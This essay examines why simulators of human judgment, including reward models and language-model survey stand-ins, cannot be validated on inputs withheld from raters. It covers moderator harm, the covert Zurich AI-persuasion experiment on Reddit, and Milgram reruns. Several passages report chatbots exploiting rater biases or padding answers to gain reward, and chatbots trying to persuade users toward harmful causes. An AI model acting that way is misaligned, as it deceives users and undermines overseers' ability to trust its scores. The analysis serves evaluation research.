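# Checking models of human judgment on inputs that people are not shown

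## What it means to test a model of human judgment

A simulator of human judgment is a computer model that predicts a person's ratings, choices, beliefs or reactions. The input can be a chatbot's message, a survey question, a photograph or a whole conversation. Some simulators are small classifiers that output one number. Others are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, instructed to answer as a certain kind of person would. Developers use simulators because collecting judgments from people is slow and expensive. To test a simulator, they usually show the same inputs to real people and count how often its predictions match their responses.

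Suppose a simulator predicts how helpful people would find a chatbot's messages, on a scale from 1 to 7, and does well on several thousand ordinary messages about recipes and tax forms. A developer then runs it on a manipulative message that invents a deadline and a crowd of happy customers to get the reader to move their savings into a worthless fund. The simulator outputs a 6. The developer could check this prediction by showing the message to a few hundred people, but some of them might act on it, and a high rating might mean only that the manipulation had worked.

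A *rater* is a person whose answers developers use to train or test a simulator. The *permitted range* is the set of inputs that raters may see, so researchers can collect human answers to them. A *withheld input* is one that researchers will not or are not allowed to show raters.

Many of the difficulties are sharpest for one kind of simulator, the *reward model*, which developers train on human comparisons and then use as the target when they train a chatbot. Raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model assigns each reply a score r, and a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

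P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices that raters made. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only the differences count, adding ten points to the score of every reply to a given prompt changes no prediction, so a score on its own does not show whether a reply is good.

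### Why some inputs never reach a rater

Researchers withhold inputs for three reasons. First, the input may harm the rater, as scenes of torture or encouragement to self-harm can. Much of the evidence for this comes from studies of content moderators, who view such material for a living. Second, it may be illegal to view or possess the input, as it is in many countries with child sexual abuse imagery. Finally, the input may corrupt the judgment researchers want to collect, as the savings message does.

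An informed adult can consent to look at upsetting material, and an ethics board may allow it. But consent does not exempt anyone from a criminal statute. It also does not prevent a corrupted judgment, because the savings message still affects the rating of a volunteer who signed a form before reading it.

*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) points out that crowdworkers may opt out of rating highly sensitive content. The remaining ratings can then overrepresent milder material and raters who are less easily upset. As long as somebody rated the content, this is a smaller problem than having no ratings at all, because there are still some human judgments to compare with the model's.

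### Exposed response and considered judgment

The question "How would people rate this message?" can be about either of two things. The *exposed response* is what a person would say or do after seeing the input, including any effect of manipulation. The *considered judgment* is what the same person would say about the input if they could assess it without it harming or manipulating them.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, 2019) describes an earlier and more ambitious target than considered judgment. The paper discusses training AI systems on people's answers to questions about what is better or worse. It argues that direct answers can be wrong because people have biases, lack expert knowledge and cannot think for long enough about some questions. One alternative is to aim for the answer a person would give without biases, with all the knowledge in the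 world and unlimited time to think, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Considered judgment, by contrast, removes only the input's effect on the reader.

The two readings usually have the same answer for a recipe, but they differ for the savings message. Suppose a typical rater gives the message a 6, but changes it to a 1 after learning that the deadline and the customers were made up. A simulator that outputs 6 predicts the exposed response exactly but misses the considered judgment by five points, and a simulator that outputs 1 does the reverse. Willing raters cannot settle which simulator is better at predicting considered judgment, because each of them gives a 6, and adding more raters would only make the estimate of the exposed response more precise.

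The quantity a developer needs depends on the job. A bank estimating how many customers a scam would fool needs the exposed response. A company training a helpful chatbot needs the considered judgment, because training on exposed responses rewards the chatbot for fooling readers. Irving and Askell wrote that a system trained on human answers might have no notion of truth apart from what people call the best answer, and could come to exploit their biases without intentional deception.

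Researchers can tell raters about the trick in a manipulative message beforehand if they know what it is, but not if nobody has yet recognised the message as manipulative. Irving and Askell proposed something similar for debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. They suggested starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. They also worried that results from such experiments would have to carry over to far more capable systems, which they called a hard ask.

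It is also not always clear what counts as considered judgment. Irving and Askell were unsure whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people, whose moral judgments mix reasoning with other things, and some of that doubt applies to considered judgment, a less demanding notion. For example, a charity's photograph of a hungry child moves donors, and people disagree about whether the donors' pity distorts their judgment or is a proper part of it.

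### Why held-out accuracy does not carry over

The standard evidence for a simulator is its held-out accuracy. Developers set aside part of the labelled data, train on the rest, and check the simulator's predictions against the labels they set aside. Every held-out input has a human label, so all of them lie in the permitted range. Strictly speaking, a score of 98% measures accuracy only within that range.

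The average test score may not even describe how well the model performs across the permitted range in actual use. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, note that this score can hide much worse performance if the model makes more errors on the inputs that are common in use than on those common in the test. A difference between the inputs on which developers trained or tested a model and those it later receives is called *distribution shift*.

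With reward models, developers cause the shift themselves, because they train the chatbot towards whatever scores well and so towards replies unlike the ones that raters compared. Zhao calls the resulting loss of accuracy a reward-model generalization gap and illustrates it with length. Raters often prefer detailed answers because the terse ones leave out important qualifications. A reward model that has learned "longer is better" and one that has learned "more complete is better" could be equally accurate on held-out comparisons from such data. Their scores would differ once the chatbot began to pad its answers. Experiments have since measured how far a reward model's score can diverge from the true preference.

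Social scientists also use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) examines a practice called "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers show that a model matches people in some studies, then use it where no human data exist. Advocates have suggested extending this to designs too risky to run on people, such as new versions of the Stanford prison experiment. Hullman and colleagues argue that agreement on the tested cases cannot justify relying on the model in untested ones.

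In the largest comparison of language models with people, which drew on 156 published experiments, the models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. On socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, the replication rate fell from 77% to 42%. Material withheld from people probably resembles these topics more than it resembles the average psychology experiment, so models may also do worse on it.

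Some of the agreement between a model and human judgments may come from *leakage*, the presence of test material or its known results in the model's training data, rather than from prediction. A model trained on a famous study can reproduce its finding without being able to predict the result of a new study. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing language models with human subjects, only one of which tested the models on new scenarios against human predictions of the same data.

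Hullman and colleagues describe a sound way to extend an accuracy figure beyond the tested cases. Researchers define a finite set of scenarios, draw some at random, collect human answers to those, and estimate the model's accuracy on the whole set. The estimate holds even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios. But every scenario must have a chance of being shown to participants, so the method does not cover scenarios that are withheld from them.

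### Reweighting, and where it stops

Statisticians have a standard method for carrying an error rate from one mix of inputs to another. Write p(x) for how often an input x occurs in the labelled data and q(x) for how often it occurs among the target inputs, the ones the developer cares about. Write L(x) for the simulator's average error on x. Then:

target error = sum of q(x) · L(x) = sum of p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · L(x)

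The last expression is an average over the labelled data that weights each error by q(x)/p(x). Suppose 90% of the labelled messages are plain and 10% are pushy, and the simulator errs on 1% of the plain ones and 20% of the pushy ones. Its held-out error is 2.9%. If users will see the two kinds equally often, a plain message gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a pushy one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The reweighted error, which requires no new labels, is 10.5%.

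Ulichney and Coston use a version of this formula for medical models that are moved to a new hospital, where the old hospital recorded outcomes only for the patients whom doctors chose to test. They state four assumptions. First, among inputs with the same observed features, whether an input got a label must be unrelated to its answer. Second, the same input must have the same distribution of answers in both settings. Third, every kind of input must have had some chance of getting a label. Fourth, the ratio q(x)/p(x) must stay below some fixed limit. The first two assumptions cannot be tested directly with the available data.

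Guerdan and colleagues apply the method to ratings of chatbots, combining reweighted human ratings with ratings from simulated raters, which are language models instructed to answer as a person of a given age, race and so on. In one experiment, each labelled conversation contained a single type of harm, while the target conversations contained several. All the conversations had real human ratings, so the team could check its estimates, and it made the simulated ratings by adding controlled errors to the human ones. The intervals were meant to contain the true average rating 95% of the time. They did so in 86% of trials with the combined method and in none with simulated ratings alone.

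That result supports using simulated raters under supervision, but it concerns conversations that people could rate. The correction divides by the probability that a rater completes the rating, so the estimate becomes unstable when that probability is small and is undefined when it is zero.

*Overlap* is the condition that every kind of input of interest has some chance of appearing in the labelled data. A withheld input has p(x) = 0, so the weight q(x)/p(x) is undefined. Substituting a large number would not help, because there is no measured error to multiply.

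This makes withheld inputs different in kind from rare ones. If one labelled message in ten thousand is manipulative, it gets a very large weight and the estimate is unstable, but the estimate will eventually settle with more labels. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes the same distinction between slight overlap, which gives reweighted estimates a high variance, and no overlap, where the method does not apply without modification. *Functional-Specific Information Borrowing under Limited Overlap* (2026) finds for a related estimation problem that estimates still converge to a single answer under weak overlap, though slowly, while a region with no data leaves a range of possible answers even with infinitely many observations.

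Zhao proves that data from permitted messages cannot establish whether a simulator is right about withheld ones. Two populations of raters could agree about every permitted message and disagree about every withheld one. The permitted data would be identical for both populations, so a simulator trained on those data would give the same outputs for both. It would therefore be wrong about at least one population on each withheld message, and the data would not show which population is the real one.

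### The worst-case bound

Something does survive. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, sets out a method for missing data that makes no assumption about why the data are missing. Split the average into an observed part and a missing part, then let the missing part take its lowest and its highest possible value. For an error rate those values are 0 and 100%. If a share s of the target inputs is withheld, and the simulator's error rate on the permitted ones is e, then:

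(1 − s) · e ≤ total error ≤ (1 − s) · e + s

Suppose 95% of the inputs are permitted and the model's error rate on them is 2%. The permitted inputs then contribute 0.95 × 2%, or 1.9 percentage points, to the total error. The withheld 5% contribute between 0 and 5 points. The total error is therefore between 1.9% and 6.9%, which many developers could accept.

Now suppose the developer trains a chatbot against this simulator, and optimisation moves 60% of the inputs into the withheld region because the highest scores are there. The permitted inputs contribute 0.4 × 2%, or 0.8 points, so the total error lies between 0.8% and 60.8%. The simulator and its held-out score have not changed. The lower bound has fallen because the data are consistent with the simulator making no errors on withheld messages. The calculation is generous because it assumes the error on permitted inputs stays at 2% as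 the mix changes.

The width of the interval equals the withheld share, so more ratings from the permitted range do not shrink it. Increasing the number of labels from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the sampling error on the 2% figure from roughly 0.9 points either side to about 0.09, but the interval from 0.8% to 60.8% stays 60 points wide. Manski also notes that the method needs outcomes with a minimum and a maximum. A rating from 1 to 7 has both, but a reward model's raw score may have neither, in which case the worst-case average error in that score is unlimited.

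Letting a system decline some inputs helps only to a limited extent. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) considers systems that must answer at least a share β of their inputs, with an error rate of at most α among the answers. Even if such a system makes no mistakes on inputs supported by labelled data, it can have a valid guarantee only when the unsupported share is at most 1 − (1 − α)β. If it must answer 90% of inputs with at most 5% errors, the limit is 14.5%. At that limit, the system answers the supported 85.5% correctly and must answer another 4.5% from the unsupported region. If it gets all of those wrong, its error rate is 4.5/90, or exactly 5%. If 60% of inputs are unsupported, no procedure can give the guarantee, and the limit does not depend on the number of labelled examples. A system with no minimum share could decline every withheld input if it had a detector for them. A reward model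 is less able to decline inputs, because the chatbot's training needs a score for every reply.

### Assumptions that link the two regions

Any claim narrower than the bound needs an assumption about how the withheld inputs relate to the permitted ones. The table shows how much depends on such an assumption when the error on permitted inputs is 2%.

| Assumption about withheld inputs | Total error, 5% withheld | Total error, 60% withheld |
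|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% to 6.9% | 0.8% to 60.8% |
| Error there is at most 10% | 1.9% to 2.4% | 0.8% to 6.8% |
| Error there equals the error on permitted inputs | 2.0% | 2.0% |

People who quote held-out accuracy for all inputs are adopting the bottom row, which gives the sharpest answer but needs the strongest assumption. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility: the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the inference. He calls extrapolation from untenable assumptions "wishful extrapolation". In the middle row, someone who could defend the 10% ceiling would cut the interval from 60 points to 6 without showing anyone a withheld message, but the result would depend entirely on that defence.

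One popular shortcut is to let another model fill in the missing answers. Survey statisticians have long replaced missing replies with modelled ones, a practice that *Inference with Imputed Data* (Manski, 2022) examines. As the sample grows, the resulting average approaches the truth only if the modelled replies have the same average as the missing ones. Statisticians usually justify this by assuming that the missing replies resemble the observed ones, which nobody can test without the missing replies. The same problem arises when a second language model plays the rater on withheld inputs. Even if it agrees with the first simulator, both could be making the same mistake.

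Measuring how far the withheld inputs lie from the permitted ones needs no human labels, but distance alone does not limit a model's error on the withheld inputs. For yes-or-no classification, a theorem that Zhao sets out limits that error to the sum of three terms. The first is the model's error on the labelled inputs. The second is half a measure of distance between the two sets of inputs, based on how much the disagreement between pairs of candidate models differs from one set to the other. The third is the lowest combined error that any single candidate model achieves over both sets, and calculating it takes labels for the withheld inputs. If people judge by one rule in the permitted range and by another outside it, the third term can be large however close together the inputs lie.

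Ratings alone cannot show that a simulator that is accurate on the inputs people rated is also accurate on withheld inputs, so each attempt to check this relies on a different assumption. Engineers who test a classifier on legal stand-ins for illegal images assume that its errors on the two rise and fall together. Researchers who replace the raters with a fixed model, so that they can look up the "true" score of any input, assume that a reward model fails against that substitute in much the same way it would fail against people.

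## Content moderators and the Reddit persuasion experiment: why inputs are withheld

Researchers would need none of these assumptions if they could show people even a random sample of the withheld inputs. Content moderators have agreed to see such material as part of deciding whether social media posts break a platform's rules. By contrast, in the winter of 2024–25, researchers did not ask users of the Reddit forum r/changemyview for consent before showing them persuasive AI-generated comments that seemed to come from other users.

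### Harm to moderators and AI raters

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at a company serving the entertainment industry. They used the CORE-10, a ten-question measure of psychological distress scored from 0 to 40. The moderators averaged 10.7, compared with 4.7 in an earlier sample of the general population. About 24% had moderate to severe distress, and 34% scored 13 or more, a level that suggests clinical depression. The same research group had found higher rates, 35% and 48%, in an anonymous online survey, but traumatised moderators may have been more likely to respond to it. The newer figures are less open to this bias because most of the company's moderators took part.

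Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less than monthly. Exposure may well cause the distress, but a one-time survey cannot establish that. Moderators reported how often they saw content they found distressing, and someone who is already unwell may find more content distressing. Half of the moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved. Customer support is itself stressful, as *I've Seen Enough* (2025) points out, so it is an awkward benchmark for moderation.

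Much higher figures come from a lawsuit in Kenya against Meta, Facebook's owner, and Sama, the contractor that employed Facebook moderators in Nairobi. Stockwell (2024), in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*, reported that 144 of the 185 claimants volunteered for a psychological assessment. The assessing doctor classed 81% of them as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The rate among all 185 claimants was therefore between 63%, if none of the other 41 had severe PTSD, and 85%, if all of them did. People who sue over an injury are more likely than their colleagues to have one, so none of these figures is an estimate for moderators in general.

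*The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) used the court records to describe symptoms that lasted at least a year after people left the job. According to the records, the time limit for each decision also fell from 70 seconds to 50. The dispute was still ongoing in November 2026, when *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reported new calls for compensation.

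Researchers employed by TaskUs, an outsourcing company, found much less harm among its staff. In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) followed 311 moderators whom the company offered resilience training. They measured secondary traumatic stress, the distress that comes from witnessing other people's trauma, on a scale from 10 to 50. The average score was 21.1 in the first three months of employment and 21.2 after 11 to 16 months.

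That result calls for caution because the study had no comparison group and TaskUs screens applicants for traits that help them cope. Also, only 131 of the 311 moderators had data at the last timepoint. Those 131 had started with an average of 20.2, so the other 180 had started at about 21.8. Some of the 180 had joined too late for a third survey, but others may have left because of the work. Among the 131, stress rose by one point, which was not statistically significant.

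People who rate or test AI systems often have less protection than moderators on a payroll. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) notes that crowdworkers seldom have a human resources department or mental health support from an employer. Red-teamers, who try to provoke a model into producing harmful output, also help create the harmful material, sometimes by role-playing with the model. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) treats this as a separate source of risk, and *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes psychological research on red-teamers as limited. *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), a report by the campaign group Equidem, describes PTSD and substance dependency among the 113 data labellers and moderators interviewed for it, though such interviews can't show how common these harms are.

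*Locating Risk* (2025) lists shifts in belief among the documented effects on such workers. These shifts are a problem for testing as well as for the workers' welfare, because a rater who has grown numb to violence, or has come to believe some of the conspiracy theories they label, no longer responds like someone seeing the input for the first time.

### Whether blurring helps

Meta told Stockwell that moderators can choose to see graphic content blurred or in black and white. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested both options on US online workers, few of whom had ever been moderators. In the first experiment, 309 people judged 32 images, most of them disturbing, after being randomly assigned to see them unaltered, blurred or in greyscale. Anxiety and negative mood rose by similar amounts in all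 three groups.

In the second experiment, 365 people chose their own format. About 70% chose the unaltered images, and half of those said they wanted to judge accurately. People who chose blurring or greyscale became just as anxious as the rest, although many believed the images had affected them less. They also found their unwanted memories of the images more distressing, perhaps because more sensitive people chose the altered versions. Lewitzka and colleagues suspect viewers imagine the missing details, though their experiments could not confirm this.

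An earlier trial with working moderators, which they summarise, had mixed results. Moderators reviewed unaltered images for two weeks and then altered ones for two weeks. Greyscale increased positive mood, blurring reduced it, and neither changed negative mood.

Participants in the first experiment were almost as accurate when images were blurred or in greyscale as when they were unaltered. Of 14 images that clearly broke the rules, they flagged an average of 13.6 when the images were unaltered, 13.5 when they were blurred and 13.4 in greyscale. But this was an easy test. The researchers had picked images that people could still identify when blurred, and they had excluded anyone who got more than three of the 14 wrong. The accuracy check left out harder cases, such as a picture of a knife held to someone's neck with no visible wound.

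UNI Global Union's *Tech Workers Rising* calls for strict limits on time spent with harmful content. Moderators with daily exposure were more distressed, which gives some support to that demand. But neither experiment varied how long people worked, so a trial of shorter shifts would be better evidence.

Blurring also changes what a rater judges. If the simulator under test receives the original image and the rater sees a blurred one, researchers have to assume that the rater would have given the same answer for the original.

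### The experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a mark called a delta. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than a thousand AI-written comments there from accounts that looked like they belonged to ordinary users.

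The researchers randomly assigned each post to receive a generic argument, an argument in the style of comments that had earned deltas before, or a personalised one. For the personalised arguments, a second model guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. The team's draft paper reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate.

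Some accounts used invented identities that suited the argument, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers read each comment before posting it, to check that it was not harmful. Their instructions to the model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

The university's account shows that a project can be called "approved" even though the ethics committee's advice is not legally binding. Its arts and social sciences ethics committee examined the project in April 2024 and called this part of it exceptionally challenging. The committee advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI-generated comments. According to the forum's moderators, the plan the committee reviewed involved arguments based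 on people's values, and the team switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again.

The team wrote to the forum's moderators in March 2025, after the experiment, and the moderators told users in April. Many users were angry. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. The team said the work was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university at first argued that the risks had been minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter review, including consulting online communities before such studies. The researchers then decided not to publish.

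The lost data would have been valuable for testing a simulator because they recorded the exposed response, meaning how unsuspecting people reacted to messages written to change their minds. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as an example of why persuasion tests on people are often ethically infeasible, and notes that the experiment avoided topics such as incitement to crime. The paper's tests on harmful topics use a language model in place of the person and count how often the chatbot tries to persuade that model. This measure does not depend on whether the simulated person reacts realistically, but it also cannot show how many real people would be persuaded.

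### The argument for withholding manipulative inputs

The ethical case can be set out in four steps:

1. Respect for persons requires that people agree to take part in an experiment, knowing what it involves.
2. People who know exactly how a message will try to manipulate them react to it differently.
3. A realistic test of manipulation therefore has to conceal something.
4. Concealment is acceptable only if the risk is low and researchers repair the effects afterwards.

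If all four are right, researchers should withhold any manipulative message that carries a serious risk or has effects they cannot repair.

Respect for persons is one of three principles in the Belmont Report, which a US government commission published in 1979 and still shapes research ethics. The other two are beneficence, which covers avoiding harm and weighing risks against benefits, and justice, which concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it. The report permits incomplete disclosure if the research requires it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for *debriefing*. In a debriefing, researchers tell participants afterwards what they concealed and correct anything false.

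The claim that a warning changes people's reactions matters only when researchers want to measure how people respond to seeing the input. Even then, people can agree to some concealment without learning the details. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants consented to the study without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate, and everyone the AI had tried to persuade of a conspiracy theory received a corrective debriefing before leaving.

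Consent can also cover weeks of hidden persuasion. Participants in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) knew from the start that they might encounter persuasive information, and an alert system let the researchers respond to unsafe exchanges. The effect could have been small because the persuasion was weak or because the warning put people on guard. Repeating the experiment without the warning could separate the two explanations, but it would bring back the original ethical problem.

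These designs weaken the Zurich team's defence that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. The team may have needed to hide which comments were AI-written, but it could have done that without hiding the experiment from everyone in it. Recruited participants behave less naturally than people on a forum they use every day, so asking for consent would have made the study somewhat less realistic. I still think the missing consent is the main ethical problem, since the researchers had other ways to study the question.

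### Whether debriefing repairs the damage

Debriefing helps, but people can keep a false belief even after it has been corrected. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, gave them made-up scores, and then told them the scores were made up. People given high scores still rated their own ability higher than people given low scores rated theirs. The gap largely disappeared when the experimenters also explained how first impressions can persist after people learn they were baseless.

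In 2020, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 experiments on corrected misinformation and found that corrections did not entirely remove its influence, though the remaining effect was small on average. A small effect is tolerable if the belief concerns a quiz question. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), for instance, participants learned at the end who or what had tried to persuade them, along with the correct answers to every question that was not a forecast. The same effect would be much harder to accept after a message encouraging self-harm. Debriefing also cannot recover savings that someone has already sent to a fraudster.

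Researchers also have to be able to reach the people they deceived. On a public forum, many people read a thread without commenting, and the researchers have no record of who those readers are. A correction sent to the original poster would not reach those readers.

### The case for showing people more

Withholding a test does not keep the material away from the public. Kowal and colleagues found that many leading chatbots would try to persuade users on harmful topics, including joining a terrorist group. Users who see such a message outside an experiment get no consent form, alert system or debriefing. Public outrage may also lead companies to keep their research private. Spence and DeMarco give as one reason for this secrecy the backlash against Facebook's 2014 study, in which the company altered users' feeds to see how it affected their emotions. These are good reasons for more testing,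 but they do not show that it must be done without consent.

The objection is stronger for upsetting but legal material. In a 2015 review of 70 samples of people who had taken part in trauma research, Jaffe and colleagues found that taking part caused some immediate distress but that participants generally did not regret it. This finding applies only in part, because answering questions about past trauma is different from watching a new atrocity. Still, the amount of exposure matters. Lewitzka and colleagues put a moderator's workload at roughly 700 to 2,000 items a day, whereas their own participants saw 32 images, after a warning and with the right to withdraw.

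A useful test could involve even fewer. Suppose researchers draw 300 images at random from those they would normally withhold and want five ratings of each. With 100 volunteers, each person rates 15 images. If the simulator is wrong about 30 of the 300, its estimated error rate on such images is 10%, with a 95% interval from roughly 6.6% to 13.4%. The simulator in the earlier example, with 60% of its inputs withheld, would then have a total error rate between about 5% and 9%. Without the test, that rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 60.8%.

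The evidence about full-time moderators is a good reason not to make these tests somebody's daily job, but I don't think it justifies ruling out every small test with consenting adults.

### What each safeguard costs

Relying on volunteers changes whose judgment the test measures. Suppose 40% of the public are sensitive to violence and would rate an image 7 out of 7 for distress, while the rest would rate it 4. If 10% of the sensitive people and 50% of the others volunteer, the volunteers' average is about 4.4, while the public's is 5.2. Researchers can correct for this by giving the sensitive volunteers more weight, but only if they have measured sensitivity and some sensitive people took part. Otherwise they face the overlap problem again, with people instead of inputs. Higher pay would attract more volunteers, but it may mostly attract people who need the money, which raises the Belmont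 Report's concern about justice.

Graded exposure starts everyone on mild material and lets them decide whether to go on. It gives people a better idea of what they are consenting to, but the group shrinks at each stage. Only the people least bothered by the earlier inputs rate the most extreme ones, where researchers know least about the simulator. Earlier exposure may also have desensitised those people.

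A stopping rule ends a session when a participant shows a set level of distress or a conversation reaches a set point, as in Jerry Burger's partial rerun of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Researchers see what happened up to that point and have to infer the rest. In a persuasion study, an alert system may interrupt the conversations in which the persuasion was working best.

Debriefing, which Google DeepMind also used in its persuasion studies, makes participants harder to use again because they now expect to be deceived. It also limits how long researchers can follow an effect, since to find out whether a false belief lasts six months, they would have to leave it uncorrected for that long.

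## The Milgram obedience experiments and their reruns with language models

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, run in the early 1960s, deceived participants and badly distressed many of them, so an ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve a full repeat today. Researchers can still compare predictions about such a situation with what Milgram's participants did.

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, recruited 40 men from the New Haven, Connecticut, area for what he called a study of memory and learning. A rigged draw made each of them the "teacher" and an accomplice the "learner". The teacher saw the learner strapped into a chair, then sat in the next room at a panel of 30 switches marked from 15 to 450 volts. He was told to shock the learner for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The shocks were fake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall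 and stopped answering, and after 315 volts he fell silent. If the teacher objected, the experimenter used four set phrases in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on", and ended the session if the teacher still refused.

No one stopped before 300 volts. Five men stopped there, nine stopped between 315 and 375, and 26 of the 40 (65%) continued to 450.

### The forecasts

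Milgram described the experiment in detail to 14 psychology students at Yale and asked them how 100 Americans of various ages and occupations would behave. Their estimates of how many would reach 450 volts ranged from 0 to 3 and averaged 1.2. In a later essay, *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram reported that psychiatrists expected 4% to reach 300 volts and about one person in a thousand to reach the highest voltage.

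The essay reports that 25 of 40 people obeyed to the end. It seems to describe another version of the experiment, in which the learner demands to be let out at 150 volts. The Open University's teaching material on Milgram compares the public's forecast that people would stop at around 140 volts with an actual average of 368. That average probably also comes from the version with spoken protests, since the stopping points in the 1963 paper average 405 volts.

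The forecasters had the same task as a model that simulates human judgment. They knew a great deal about people, but few of them had probably seen a scientist order a stranger to hurt someone. Their agreement was not a sign of accuracy, since the students' estimates were within three percentage points of each other and even the most pessimistic was 62 points too low. Chance cannot explain the gap, because with a sample of 40 the 95% interval for the obedience rate is roughly 50% to 78%.

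The forecasters may have been wrong because they judged the final shock as a single request, which almost any decent person would refuse. But the teacher faced 30 small decisions, each only slightly worse than the one before, with the experimenter sitting close by. If that is why they were wrong, a language model could make the same mistake about a new situation, since it learns largely from what people write about how they and others behave.

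### Doubts about the human data

Milgram wrote that nearly all the men believed the shocks were real. On average, they rated the last few shocks 13.4 out of 14 for painfulness. Later research in his archive has cast doubt on his claim. In 2020, Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed an unpublished test from the archive and found that participants who fully believed in the shocks were more likely to refuse. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, described an analysis of the recordings which found that seemingly obedient participants broke the study's rules most of the time. "Obedience" may be the wrong word if someone keeps pressing switches but no longer runs the memory test properly.

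Even allowing for these criticisms, the forecasts were far too low. If half of the 26 men who reached 450 volts had seen through the trick and would otherwise have refused, that would leave 13 of 40, or about a third, which is still 27 times the students' average forecast.

Participants' doubts about whether the shocks were real matter to anyone who uses the 65% figure to test a simulator. That figure is the share of men in one laboratory who pressed the last switch, including any who had doubts. A model that predicted 40% for people who were certain the shocks were real could be right about those people and still fail the test.

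### Burger's partial replication

In 2006 the psychologist Jerry Burger found a way to rerun part of the experiment, which he published as *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009). He used the version with spoken protests that Milgram called Experiment 5, and stopped every session at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be released. In Milgram's original, 33 of 40 people went past that point and 26 of those 33, or 79%, continued to the end. Burger could therefore measure the first part of the process and borrow the rest:

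P(reaches 450) = P(goes past 150) × P(reaches 450, given that they went past 150)

Of the 40 people in Burger's basic version, 28 (70%) were ready to continue when he stopped them. Multiplying 70% by 79% gives an estimate that about 55% would have reached the highest voltage, compared with Milgram's 65%. Burger had expected less obedience from another 30 people who first watched an accomplice refuse, but 19 (63%) were still ready to continue.

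The 55% figure depends on assuming that people who go past 150 volts today would continue at the same rate as those who went past it 45 years earlier. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 70%. Even if the assumption holds, that rate, 79%, is estimated from only 33 people and has a 95% interval of about 62% to 89%, which alone gives the final figure a range of 44% to 63%.

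The rate might also have changed, for two reasons. Burger screened out volunteers who seemed likely to find the experiment too upsetting, and they might have stopped at different points from those he kept. Fewer people also went past 150 volts in 2006 than in Milgram's time. If the additional people who stopped there would have stopped at 300 volts in Milgram's time, those who continued were more obedient than the 33 who did so in Milgram's experiment. In the extreme case, 65% of the whole group would still reach the highest voltage, which is 93% of those who went past 150 volts.

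Still, the 79% figure was measured in people in nearly the same situation. Burger had it only because Milgram had already run the part of the experiment that Burger was unwilling to run, and no such data exist for most inputs that are withheld from people.

### Reruns with language models

When there is no record of how people behaved in a situation, researchers can simulate the participants with a language model, but nobody can check the simulation's answer without real participants. Wang, Tang and He (2025), in *From ChatGPT to DeepSeek*, list reduced ethical concerns among the advantages of language-model simulations and give the Stanford prison experiment as an example of the harm that simulations avoid.

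In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) ran an early simulation of Milgram's experiment with a version of GPT-3. They created 100 simulated participants by varying the title and surname. For each participant, a program wrote the start of a record of the experiment, and the model continued it one step at a time with a sentence such as "Mr. Lopez shocks the learner". The same model, given further prompts, classified each sentence as giving the shock, not giving it or quitting, and the program added the experimenter's set phrases where needed.

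In this simulation, 75 of the 100 participants went to the end. Of the 25 who quit, 23 stopped after the 300-volt level, which is also where Milgram's participants began to refuse. With samples of this size, the difference between the simulation's 75% and Milgram's 65% could easily be due to chance.

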